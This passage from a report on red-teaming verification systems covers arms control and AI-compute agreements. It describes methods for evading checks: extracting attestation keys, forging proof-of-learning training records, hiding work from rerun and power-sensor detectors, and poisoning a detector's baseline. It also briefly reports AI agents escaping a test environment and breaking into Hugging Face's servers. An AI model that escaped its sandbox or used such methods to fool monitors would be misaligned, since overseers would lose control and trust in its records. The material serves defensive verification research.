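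The first two costs come from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and KU Leuven. Earlier researchers had estimated that a recording setup cost around $170,000, so the barrier to this kind of attack was mostly an overestimate of its cost.

The most serious result for verification is the theft of *attestation keys*, the secret keys that a processor uses to sign its statements. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail team as saying that it extracted such keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With a stolen key, a host could run any program and sign a statement that the machine was running the declared one. The team also used stolen keys to bypass the equivalent protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

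#### The makers' reply

AMD and Intel did not dispute that the attacks work. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* states that the company plans no fix for Battering RAM because the attack is outside its published threat model (adversary model). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Both companies had known about Battering RAM since February 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Intel said some of its processors have an extra memory encryption feature that can help, and urged customers to physically secure their machines.

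For ordinary cloud computing, this position is defensible. A bank that rents a server mostly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely. The cloud company guards the building and would lose its business if customers learned that it was tapping their memory. Stopping physical attacks would probably make processors slower or more expensive for everyone, including the many customers who don't need it.

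In a verification agreement, the host is the suspected attacker, and it owns the building, the machine and the memory modules. Intel's advice doesn't help an inspector, because it relies on the customer to protect the machine, and here the customer is the host. The physical attack that the bounty excludes may also be the host's cheapest option. A bounty that excluded physical access could run for ten years without a valid report and still not reduce the risk from an interposer.

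The inspector could try to restore the missing protection by sealing each server in a tamper-indicating case. This would bring back all the problems with seals, in a building full of machines that need repairs. The inspector would also have to seal more than the machines under inspection, because a host could steal a key from an unsealed server and use it to sign for work done elsewhere. The inspector would need a list of the keys belonging to declared machines, and evidence that nobody had tampered with any of those machines before sealing.

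A treaty body should therefore read the exclusions before the results. If the host could easily carry out an excluded attack, the inspector needs another safeguard against it, and someone has to test that safeguard too.

### The Swiss Post voting test

In 2019 Swiss Post, Switzerland's postal service, tested a new internet voting system. The result shows how a flaw can go unnoticed in a well-funded test because of the test's scope. From 25 February to 24 March, Swiss Post invited the public to attack a copy of the system in a mock election. More than 3,000 people registered. The top payment was 50,000 Swiss francs, for changing votes without being detected. The rules excluded several kinds of attack, including flooding the servers with traffic, tricking staff and attacking voters' own computers.

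Nobody managed to change a vote. Swiss Post accepted 16 reports, all of minor problems. On this evidence alone, the system looked strong.

Swiss Post had also released the source code, initially to people who registered and accepted conditions on publishing what they found. On 12 March, while the intrusion test was still running, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw in the code, which they had studied outside the paid test. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni independently found the same flaw.

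The flaw was in the part of the system that was meant to make the count verifiable:

1. Several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes, so that nobody can link a vote to a voter.
2. Each server also produces a mathematical proof that it has only shuffled the votes and has not replaced any.
3. The proof is reliable only if nobody knows a hidden relationship between certain numbers that it uses.
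4. The code let the server generate those numbers without showing that it had done so honestly.

A dishonest server could choose numbers whose relationship it knew, replace votes, and produce a false proof that passed every check. This weakness is very similar to the one in the Dual EC random number generator.

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would first have to control its secured computers and get help from insiders. This was true, and it explains why thousands of people attacking from outside were unlikely to find the flaw. But the proof was meant to let people check the count without trusting whoever ran the servers. The intrusion test had examined whether outsiders could break in, so it did not test the system's most important claim, which was about what insiders could do. Swiss Post also said that its supplier, Scytl, had known about the error since 2017 but had not fully corrected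 it.

Researchers reported more flaws the same month. One affected an older version that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that version before the May vote.

Swiss Post changed its approach for the replacement system. From 2021 it published the specifications and code in stages, without requiring registration, and let researchers publish their findings. It also opened a permanent bounty for the documents and code that pays up to 250,000 francs. The federal government separately paid independent experts, including Pereira, Teague and Haines, to examine the system. Researchers in France soon found a way to break the secrecy of votes under certain conditions, and Swiss Post fixed the flaw. Three cantons began using the new system for some voters in June 2023.

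The new arrangement is clearly better, mainly because people can now examine the security claims as well as one running copy of the system. For a warhead detector whose design has to stay secret, the two governments could still ask a separate team to assume the host is dishonest and attack the procedure's logic on paper.

### What a flaw is worth

Bounties rely on money to attract attackers, but other buyers might pay more for the same flaw. Harris and colleagues report that FETT's largest payment was at least $50,000. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered up to $7 million, or 140 times $50,000, for ways to break into iPhones.

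The value of undetected cheating to a state is harder to estimate. One rough guide is what states spend on the weapons that an agreement would limit. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. Suppose that a government values a successful deception at 1% of one year's spending, or about $950 million. A flaw that raised its chance of success by just one percentage point would then be worth $9.5 million:

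| Payment or value | Amount | Multiple of FETT's reported top payment |
|---|---|---|
| FETT's reported top payment | $50,000 | 1 |
| Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone exploit | $7 million | 140 |
| One extra percentage point of success for the state | $9.5 million | 190 |
| The whole deception | $950 million | 19,000 |

No sponsor can outbid other buyers at these prices, but sponsors may not need to. Most researchers would refuse to help a state cheat on an arms agreement. iPhone exploits are also expensive partly because many governments want them, whereas the host may be the only buyer for a flaw in a specialised detector. But a host can have its own scientists look for flaws, and no bounty would persuade them to report what they find.

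Low payments matter more because they limit how hard honest people search. If each of the ten FETT flaws had earned $50,000, the researchers would have averaged about $38 an hour, and most would still have earned nothing. That may be enough for work on evenings and weekends, but it is unlikely to persuade a group of specialists to drop their other work for three months.

Suppose an analysis takes 300 person-days of eight hours, specialists cost $150 an hour, and they have a 30% chance of finding a flaw. The work costs $360,000, so the prize would have to be $1.2 million for the team to break even on average, and more if other teams might report the flaw first. The sponsor could instead hire the team for $360,000. This would cost the sponsor the same on average as the $1.2 million prize, but the team would be paid whether or not it found a flaw, and the sponsor could ask for a record of every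 attack that failed.

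## Who the red team answers to

A red team reports to whoever hired it, which in arms control is usually one of two governments that distrust each other. This matters most when the team says it found nothing, because it may have found a flaw and told only its own government. A successful attack leaves little room for doubt, because a team that can get a dummy past a detector can do it again while both sides watch.

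### When it pays to keep a flaw secret

Suppose two states inspect each other with the same instrument, and one state's red team finds a way to fool it. If the state reports the flaw, both sides get a better instrument. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw later to cheat, or to spy if the flaw leaks secrets.

*Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia) analyses the same choice for software, where a state can tell the manufacturer about a flaw or save it for a cyberattack. Its payoffs also suit a treaty instrument. Both states get 0 if the instrument is fixed. If only one state knows about an unfixed flaw, that state gains 1 and its rival loses 1. Each state also loses an amount s, between 0 and 1, whenever the flaw is left unfixed. In a treaty, s could include the damage to both states if the flaw became public and the agreement collapsed. Each cell below gives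 the finder's payoff and then the rival's.

| Finder's choice | Rival doesn't have the flaw | Rival has it and keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Keep it secret | 1 − s, −1 − s | −s, −s |

If q is the chance that the rival also has the flaw or will find it, keeping it secret is worth on average

(1 − q)(1 − s) + q(−s) = 1 − q − s

Reporting the flaw is worth 0, so the finder does better by keeping it secret whenever q + s is less than 1. If s is 0.3, secrecy is better when q, the chance that the rival has the flaw, is below 70%.

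Data from ordinary software suggest that q is usually much lower than that. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that independent parties had rediscovered 12.7% of more than 2,600 software flaws. A RAND study of one group's private collection of exploits, described in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, put the chance of independent discovery within a year at 5.7%. If that annual chance stayed the same, the chance over ten years, a plausible service life for treaty equipment, would be 44%. But a state could use the flaw until the rival found it, so the ten-year figure overstates how much the risk of rediscovery discourages secrecy.

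AI seems to be raising q. Bagnall (2026) estimates in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, receives duplicate reports of perhaps a third of its valid security bugs. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, also sees independent groups using AI to find the same flaw before developers have released a fix. If q is one-third, secrecy is worthwhile only if s is below 0.67, compared with 0.87 at the 2017 rate.

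These figures may not apply to a treaty instrument. Anyone can search Samba's code, while perhaps only two governments would have the instrument. But the rival's scientists would have a copy and might search it with similar AI models. The figures also come from people who report what they find, so they are weak evidence about intelligence agencies.

Moore and colleagues found that it is stable for both states to report everything they find only when the rediscovery rate, s, is exactly 1. At any lower rate, a state that knows its rival always reports can keep its own finding secret at little risk, because the worst outcome is that the rival later finds the flaw and reports it, which leaves both states with a payoff of 0.

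The model leaves out two reasons to report a flaw. States deal with each other repeatedly, and one that hid a flaw may suffer for it if the rival finds out. A state that intends to comply also gains nothing from knowing how to cheat, so it may prefer to report the flaw and stop its rival from using it too. Dark Reading's *To Stockpile or Not to Stockpile Zero-Days?* quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye making this argument about cyber weapons. He says that if the United States disclosed the flaws it had found, it would disarm everyone without having to verify a treaty. But the rival can't tell whether a state that reports no flaws is complying or saving one for later.

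Red teams have a stronger incentive to report flaws when inspections go in only one direction. Only the host can exploit a flaw that lets a dummy pass inspection, so the inspector's team has good reason to report it. The host's team has the same reason to report a flaw that leaks the host's secrets. When two states inspect each other, each could exploit both kinds of flaw, which weakens its team's incentive to report them.

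A state might report a flaw more readily if it knew that its rival had found the same one. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states compare their secret collections of software flaws and learn only which ones they share, without a neutral authority. After a match, the finder would know that it is in the right-hand column of the table, where reporting is always better. However, the system can match a flaw only if both states describe it identically. Reinhold and colleagues use the type of weakness, the affected platform and the faulty function, but admit that two descriptions of one flaw can still differ. Descriptions of a badly placed seal would be even harder to standardise. The system also doesn't help with flaws that only one state has found, which are the most valuable kind.

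### Whose team could both sides believe?

Two rival states could choose among at least seven arrangements. The ratings below are judgements, and some of the examples involve reviewing or designing a system more than attacking it.

| Whose team | Expertise | Access to secrets | Motive to find flaws | Motive to report them to both sides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | High | Full | Mixed, since flaws embarrass colleagues | Weak | Anthropic's stress-testing team |
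| National laboratory | High | Its own state's | Strong if another group built the system | Weak | Seal attacks at Los Alamos |
| Separate team from each state | High | Its own state's | Very strong | Weak if the flaw helps its own state | American and Russian teams at Snezhinsk, 1998 |
| Joint team | High | Whatever both states release | Strong, but members may hold back ideas | Strong for anything found together | British-American dismantlement work, 2010–11 |
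| International body | Often borrowed from members | Limited | Moderate | Fairly strong | IAEA |
| Neutral academics | High outside weapons work | Very little | Strong, because a break makes a reputation | Strong | Experts who examined Swiss Post's voting system |
| Open publication | Anyone interested | None | Depends on the prestige of the target | Strong for academics, weak for spies | NIST's cryptography contests |

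A developer can most easily use its own red team, but rivals will find that team's results the hardest to believe. In 2025 Anthropic asked its internal stress-testing team and METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Both endorsed Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and arguments. Anthropic says the exercise led it to substantially revise its threat models. The internal team's criticism is a good sign, but outsiders would have had less reason to believe that team's endorsement without METR's.

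Britain made a supplier's own team more credible by putting a government agency in charge of it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre belongs to the Chinese equipment maker, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre directs its work, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The evaluation centre found "sustained evidence of poor coding practices" and a vulnerability of national significance. Ernst & Young audited every year whether it could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The 2020 audit made four observations, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) judged that the independence arrangements had worked well.

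Britain's testing of Huawei equipment is probably the closest real example of a host supplying equipment while the inspector's side directs the search for flaws. It solved only half of the problem, because it protected Britain but not Huawei. The National Cyber Security Centre, which directed the search, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ might want to use the flaws that were found.

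With separate national teams, neither state has to trust the other's team, because each can rely on its own to check that the other can't cheat. But each state is then protected only against flaws that its own team finds. If that team has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw and the rival reports nothing, the flaw goes undetected 40% of the time. A second, honest team with an independent 60% chance of finding it would cut this to 16%. States without a weapons laboratory may not be able to field a capable team.

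A joint team makes it hard to hide a flaw the team has found, since half of the members work for the other side. But a member who has a promising idea can keep quiet about it and test it in their own country. The main precedent was also an exercise between allies, Britain and the United States. Hauck and Russell describe a joint design process for it, but even those two governments disagreed about who could check the equipment.

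International bodies often depend on their members for expertise, which can make them less neutral than they look. In *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, the IAEA asks member states, universities and companies for support. *Cybersecurity Assessment Methodology for International Safeguards* describes a method from Sandia for assessing the agency's digital inspection systems. Sandia is an American weapons laboratory and well qualified for this, but a state that distrusts Washington might wonder whether Sandia would tell the IAEA everything it learned. The agency could reduce this suspicion by having laboratories from rival members assess the same system separately.

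Academics and open contests are the most likely to report what they find, but neither can test the secret parts of a system. Two rival states would probably do best to have separate national teams attack the whole system and academics attack every unclassified part. A joint team would confirm reported attacks, a task in which neither side has to rely on the other's honesty.

### Pressure from sponsors

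A red team may also hold back because of its own sponsor. Johnston's *Effective Vulnerability Assessments* (2004) describes how organisations resist bad findings, based on work for more than two dozen government agencies and companies. Managers often treat a fix as a shameful admission of earlier negligence, and see the assessors, rather than the weaknesses they find, as the threat. Some organisations retaliate against people who raise concerns.

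Sponsors can also put less obvious pressure on a red team through its funding. Johnston divides an assessment into 13 steps and says that many assessments stop after the eighth, in which the team estimates which attacks are feasible. Sponsors are reluctant to pay for the remaining steps, which include demonstrating the attacks, testing countermeasures and writing the final report. A sceptical manager can then dismiss the findings as theoretical.

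Johnston's account is plausible, but it is one practitioner's experience and includes no count of how often these things happened. His team also had an interest in promoting thorough assessments. The wider evidence is no stronger. The University at Albany's review of red-team practices reports a consensus that teams must be independent, but the support for it is anecdotal, with "no empirical validation".

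Johnston goes too far when he argues that, because undiscovered flaws always exist, a sponsor should reject any assessment that finds none and hire different assessors. This would counter the pressure to find nothing, but it would encourage teams to report trivial flaws so that they get paid. Requiring a log of failed attacks would be a better safeguard.

#### Access and redaction in AI evaluation

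AI companies have recently given outside evaluators confidential evidence, which requires agreement on what the evaluators may publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. METR also stated that the report notes every company redaction that was important to its conclusions.

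METR has gone further in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. It read the unredacted report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them (METR, 2026). For a separate report on the automation of research, METR published both its original review and an update that anticipated Anthropic's changes (METR, 2026), so readers can see how its judgement changed after Anthropic responded.

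Treaty partners could copy these terms, since they let the owner protect secrets without letting it rewrite the evaluator's conclusions. But an AI company can stop inviting an evaluator whose reviews it dislikes. A treaty could make access compulsory, so the evaluator would not have to worry about being invited back.

#### The dispute at OpenAI

A sponsor can also clash with its own staff over what they tell an evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company.

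The two sides give incompatible accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. In a joint letter, the three deny any foul play in their communication with METR and say they fear OpenAI will use the firings to justify limiting auditors' access.

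OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

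The published evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to fire people who mishandle secrets, and confidentiality may prevent it from giving details. But staff who don't know what conduct led to the firings may become more cautious about speaking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended. In a warhead inspection, a dispute like this would be easier to resolve if the parties had agreed before the test on written rules for what the host's staff may tell a red team.

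### Safeguards for independence

The red team should keep its test plan from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the equipment for it. In a weapons plant, the host must approve anything that could affect safety or reveal secrets, so the plan can't be completely hidden. As a compromise, the host's safety officers can approve a long list of possible attacks, from which the team secretly chooses a few.

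The parties should agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the results. Johnston suggests a minimum that would suit even a classified system: a summary of who did the assessment, what it cost, how many attacks succeeded and how long they took to develop and carry out. Anyone who claims that a device has been assessed would have to supply this summary, which would show if the test was hurried without revealing how to repeat an attack. Johnston also wants the full report to reach senior managers unedited.

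If each country has its own red team, both teams could submit their sealed findings to both governments on the same day. Otherwise, a state could wait to see what its rival reported and then admit only to the same flaws. Each team could first hand over a hash (a digital fingerprint) of its report, so that it couldn't change the report undetected after seeing the other team's. Sealing a report doesn't prove that it is complete, but if one team repeatedly leaves out flaws that the other finds, its government will have to explain why.

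Planted flaws would make it riskier for a state's red team to withhold a finding. Suppose a neutral organiser hides five flaws in the test equipment, and the team finds all five and a real one. If the team can't tell them apart and withholds one, it has a five-in-six chance of picking a planted flaw. The state couldn't exploit that flaw later, because the organiser will remove it, and its absence from the report is evidence that the team withheld it. This works only if the planted flaws look as useful as real ones and both sides trust the organiser.

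Paying a team for each valid defeat gives it a reason to keep looking but, like a bug bounty, is unlikely to change a government's decision about whether to report a flaw. In the earlier table, the payment would have to exceed 1 − q − s to make reporting worthwhile. If q is 0.13 and s is 0.3, that is 57% of the value of being the only state that knows about the flaw.

Rotating the assessors prevents a team from becoming too friendly with a developer and brings in people with different skills. But rotation can happen too fast. Johnston found that assessments spread over a long period usually gave better results than short, intense ones with the same number of working hours. One solution is to replace a third of the team each year.

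Disputed results need a procedure that neither side can use to stall. A team that claims to have defeated an instrument could have 30 days to repeat the attack in front of both parties, on a copy that the parties pick at random. If it succeeds, the inspector stops relying on that instrument until both sides approve a fix. If it fails, the instrument stays in use and the team can try again later. Requiring a demonstration protects an honest host from false claims, but it rules out attacks that are too dangerous or expensive to perform. A panel with one expert from each side and a third whom both accept could judge those attacks from a written analysis.

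### The case against publishing flaws

Publishing a flaw in a system already in use can help cheaters exploit it before anyone can fix it. Software companies have long made this argument. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager, Scott Culp, complained that researchers were publishing too much information about how to break into its products. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* (2001) replied that Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes.

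Recent figures give some support to both sides. Joos (2026) reports in *AI finds plenty of security flaws* that researchers traced 1,061 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery, and that attackers are known to have used only 14 of them, or 1.3%. But half of the flaws that attackers do exploit now have a first confirmed attack within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier. Bagnall also warns that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from an announcement or a fix. The low rate of exploitation should not reassure treaty members much, since a state needs only one flaw and would try to leave no trace of using it.

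Physical equipment makes the problem worse because it takes longer to fix. Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* scores a flaw on 18 factors, with a higher score favouring publication. For the number of organisations affected, a flaw gets the full 200 points before the device is deployed and 20 once two or three organisations use it. An unknown adversary adds 100 points and a fully identified one adds none, because defenders can more easily keep information from an adversary they know. The scores are subjective, but they sensibly suggest publishing flaws in a prototype and being much more careful once two states depend on the instrument.

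Keeping quiet also has drawbacks. Johnston notes that vague warnings rarely persuade security managers to act, and the host may already know about the flaw. Suppose that a fix takes one year and the instrument will otherwise stay in service for ten. If the inspector reveals the flaw, the host can use it for one year. If the inspector says nothing and leaves the flaw in place, a host that already knows about it can use it for all ten years. By this measure, revealing the flaw is better when there is more than a 10% chance that the host already knows. AI will probably raise the chance above 10% for more flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that as the cost of searching falls towards zero, adversaries will find flaws with or without disclosure.

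In ordinary computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw can tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to prepare a fix. Under a treaty, a private report to both parties reveals the flaw to the host, who is the suspected cheater. Publishing the report as well mainly informs outsiders, such as other states that use the same equipment. An inspector who finds a serious flaw might therefore wait to tell anyone until another check is in place, such as measuring some containers with a second kind of instrument.

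## Attacking prototypes for AI verification

No state yet relies on equipment for checking an AI agreement, so researchers can attack the prototypes and publish the results at little risk. Nobody has negotiated the rules either, so engineers must guess what inspectors will need to check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples: that certain chips are not training models, that the model in use is the one that passed certain tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Inspectors may also need to know where the chips are.

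An agreement might allow *inference*, which means running a finished model, but limit *training*, which adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Scher and Thiergart (2025) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the two are hard to tell apart inside a chip because both consist of basic arithmetic.

### Four kinds of evidence

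A trusted execution environment can sign a statement about which program and model a processor has loaded, and an inspector can check the signature from anywhere. The inspector has to trust the chip's maker and assume that the host can't extract the signing key. University researchers extracted such a key in 2025 with cheap circuit boards.

Network taps record what enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on every outside cable that computes hashes of the traffic. The host keeps the data and the inspector keeps the hashes. If the inspector later demands part of the data and the host alters it, it will no longer match its hash. A host could still hide messages in the timing of the traffic, so the design includes a gateway to remove such channels. Cankaya and colleagues expect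 a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

Power measurement relies on a chip's current rising and falling in a different pattern during training. The inspector can clamp a sensor around the supply cable without opening the computer.

Recomputation means rerunning a random sample of the declared work on a computer the inspector trusts, and comparing the results. It can show that a record is false, but it can't find work the host left out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, therefore combines it with taps on the cables, and with guards and cameras to stop the host from rewiring anything.

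### Forging a record of training

Researchers have been attacking one form of recomputation since 2021, when *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues) proposed a way to prove that somebody had trained a model. The method was meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to check outsourced work. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights and records which data it used. A checker starts from one saved copy, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the next copy. Chips introduce small rounding differences, so the checker accepts any result within a set distance of that copy. To save effort, the checker repeats only the largest steps.

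Jia and colleagues argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computing as training the model. An AI agreement would depend heavily on this claim, because if forgery took little computing, a host could declare a long, innocent training run, fake most of it, and use the chips for something else.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, refuted the claim within months. They fabricated a series of saved copies of the model that were very close together, then altered the training images imperceptibly so that training on them barely changed the model. When the checker repeated a step, the result fell within the accepted distance. Honest training of their small image classifier took 78,000 gradient computations, which determine how to adjust the weights. Forgery took 31 per faked step, and a record of just over 1,000 steps could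 pass, so forgery needed about 40% as much computing as honest training.

All seven inventors of proof-of-learning and one new colleague then studied the forgery. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that it worked only because Zhang's team had let the cheater choose how far apart the saved copies were. The forgery failed when the checker set an interval and a tolerance about ten times smaller.

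But they also found attacks that took less computation and did not need this advantage. In one, the forger moved the weights in a straight line towards the finished model and declared a training speed so slow that every step was smaller than the tolerance. This attack passed even when the checker repeated every step. In another, the forger exploited the rule about checking the largest steps by doing five large steps honestly in each pass through the data and faking the rest.

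Fang and colleagues suggested making the tolerance proportional to the size of each step, which stopped all the attacks known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop other attacks, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how training works. Few designers have attacked their own system so openly, which makes the result more convincing.

The idea has since moved to larger models. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, attacked a version of proof-of-learning by slightly altering the training so that a model would give particular wrong answers. This is how often they succeeded:

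| Steps between saved copies | Language model (Qwen3-4B) | Text classifier (BERT) | Image classifier (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Honest reruns drift further apart over longer intervals, so the checker has to accept larger differences. Saving more copies would help, but Su and colleagues would need about 90 terabytes to save a small part of the language model after every step of a million-step run.

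Their own system, OVIG, compares gradients instead of weights. It also looks at the whole spread of differences, because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights. The same attack never succeeded against it, even at 2,000 steps, and neither did four simpler kinds of cheating, such as skipping a tenth of the data. Repeating 5% of the run added 14% to the computing required.

The attack used the 100 answers that were easiest to change, so the null result is fairly strong evidence about that attack. However, OVIG's designers ran the attack themselves and excluded others, such as tampering with the optimiser, the part of the training program that remembers earlier steps. OVIG also relies on a deposit to deter cheating, because opening only 25 of 500 intervals, as in the example above, gives a 5% chance of catching one altered interval. The deposit of about $500 is meant to deter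 a contractor, but no deposit would deter a state in the same way.

Low sampling rates also allow what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls "glue-ing", in which a host presents pieces of different training runs as one run. Only the joins are fake, and a random sample will probably miss them. Checking the largest steps would help to find the joins, but Fang and colleagues showed how to mislead a checker who checks only those steps. An inspector should therefore check both the largest steps and a random sample, and should limit what kinds of training run a host may declare.

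### Rerunning a model's answers

A language model chooses each *token*, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so an inspector who reruns a request may get a different answer even if the host is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves most of this problem by having both sides start from the same random number. Over 98% of the tokens then match. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider who had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. Smaller changes were harder to detect. For one model, a slight increase in the randomness of the answers was difficult to distinguish from the differences in output between two types of chip.

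Some other methods compare a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a cheater could get around them by writing any text, running it through the declared model afterwards, and recording the matching activity. The record would show that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

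DiFR's remaining mismatches could also let a host pass off a deliberate change as rounding error. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tried to remove this excuse. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the chip type, software, number format and number of requests processed together were the same, except with a few programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also simulated the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not need the same chip as the host. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also aim to reproduce a chip's rounding on another machine.

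Checking for an exact match could even expose hidden work, because slipping an undeclared request into a batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. But Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the rounding when a model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a host might be able to hide extra requests there without leaving a trace. The experiments compared honest runs under different conditions, so a red team could usefully start by trying this attack.

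A host could also do forbidden work between the declared jobs. To detect this, an inspector might add up the operations in the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart warn that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so the inspector has to allow a margin, which a host could use for forbidden work.

### Disguising training from a power sensor

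Sensors inside a chip already report its power use, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from these readings. Their test included 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, report that the detector averaged about 98% accuracy across 20 families of disguise it had not seen before, but caught only 43% of the hardest family. They also point out that the host's own software reports the readings, so a host could replay old ones while running something else.

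Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a chip designed for AI. They made 1,610 five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other kinds of program. On undisguised work, their detector was 97% accurate with models excluded from its training data. They then tried four disguises, excluding each one from the training data before testing the detector on it. It detected three of the four at least 99% of the time.

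The fourth disguise was to train only a small add-on to the model and scatter the updates among ordinary requests. The detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for a brief dip in the current raised this to at least 98%. But Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the detector would catch disguises they did not think of.

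In tests, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A negotiator could use these figures to estimate how much a host would gain by cheating, even if some disguises work.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns what declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it does not have to predict disguises. In November 2026, Kimpson reported that the detector had caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and had raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. By the formula for blind trials, 188 catches with no misses put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1.6%. But all the episodes used the same disguise on the same chip on one day, so they are much weaker evidence about new disguises.

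Kimpson then tried to corrupt the detector itself, which is a more worrying kind of attack. The detector has to record samples of the declared work on the host's chips, and a host could run some training during the recording. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about half an hour of recordings completely hid one kind of later training. An inspector would not have noticed, because the detector raised no extra alarms. Testing the detector with ordinary training would not have revealed the problem either, because it still caught that more than 99% of the time.

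Both studies used an H200 that Amodo hosts, and Kimpson assumed that the host could not touch the sensor. Kimpson also did not test a cheater who adjusts a disguise after seeing what the detector catches. The deceptions in the 1967 uranium assays improved in this way until the inspectors caught none of them.

### Which parts are untested

These attacks targeted single methods in small experiments. Amodo also keeps a status report, the Verification SitRep, which grades progress towards complete systems. Its grades appear second-hand in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a post from a start-up that works on verification. According to Lucid, the algorithms for recomputation have made significant progress, but almost everything needed to turn them into a working system has not. Amodo graded these parts "not on track":

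- the security of the servers that would do the recomputation
- reporting the results of verification
- making sure that network taps are installed correctly
- physical security and audits

Red-teaming of recomputation had not begun. The forgeries of proof-of-learning don't contradict this, because they defeated a method without attacking the servers, cables and people around it. Lucid has an interest in drawing attention to the gap, since its own project is meant to fill it, but the studies described here support the assessment because none of them attacked a complete system.

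FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations, brought over 100 people together in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 for a workshop on similar concerns. The programme, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), covered how to test verification systems against evasion, spoofing and hidden parallel computing, and what red-teaming frameworks and data this would require. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), concludes that signed statements from hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. It describes measurements from outside the computer as more robust against some kinds of manipulation. Kimpson's later results support this only if the inspector can also keep the host from corrupting the samples.

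### Lucid's testbed

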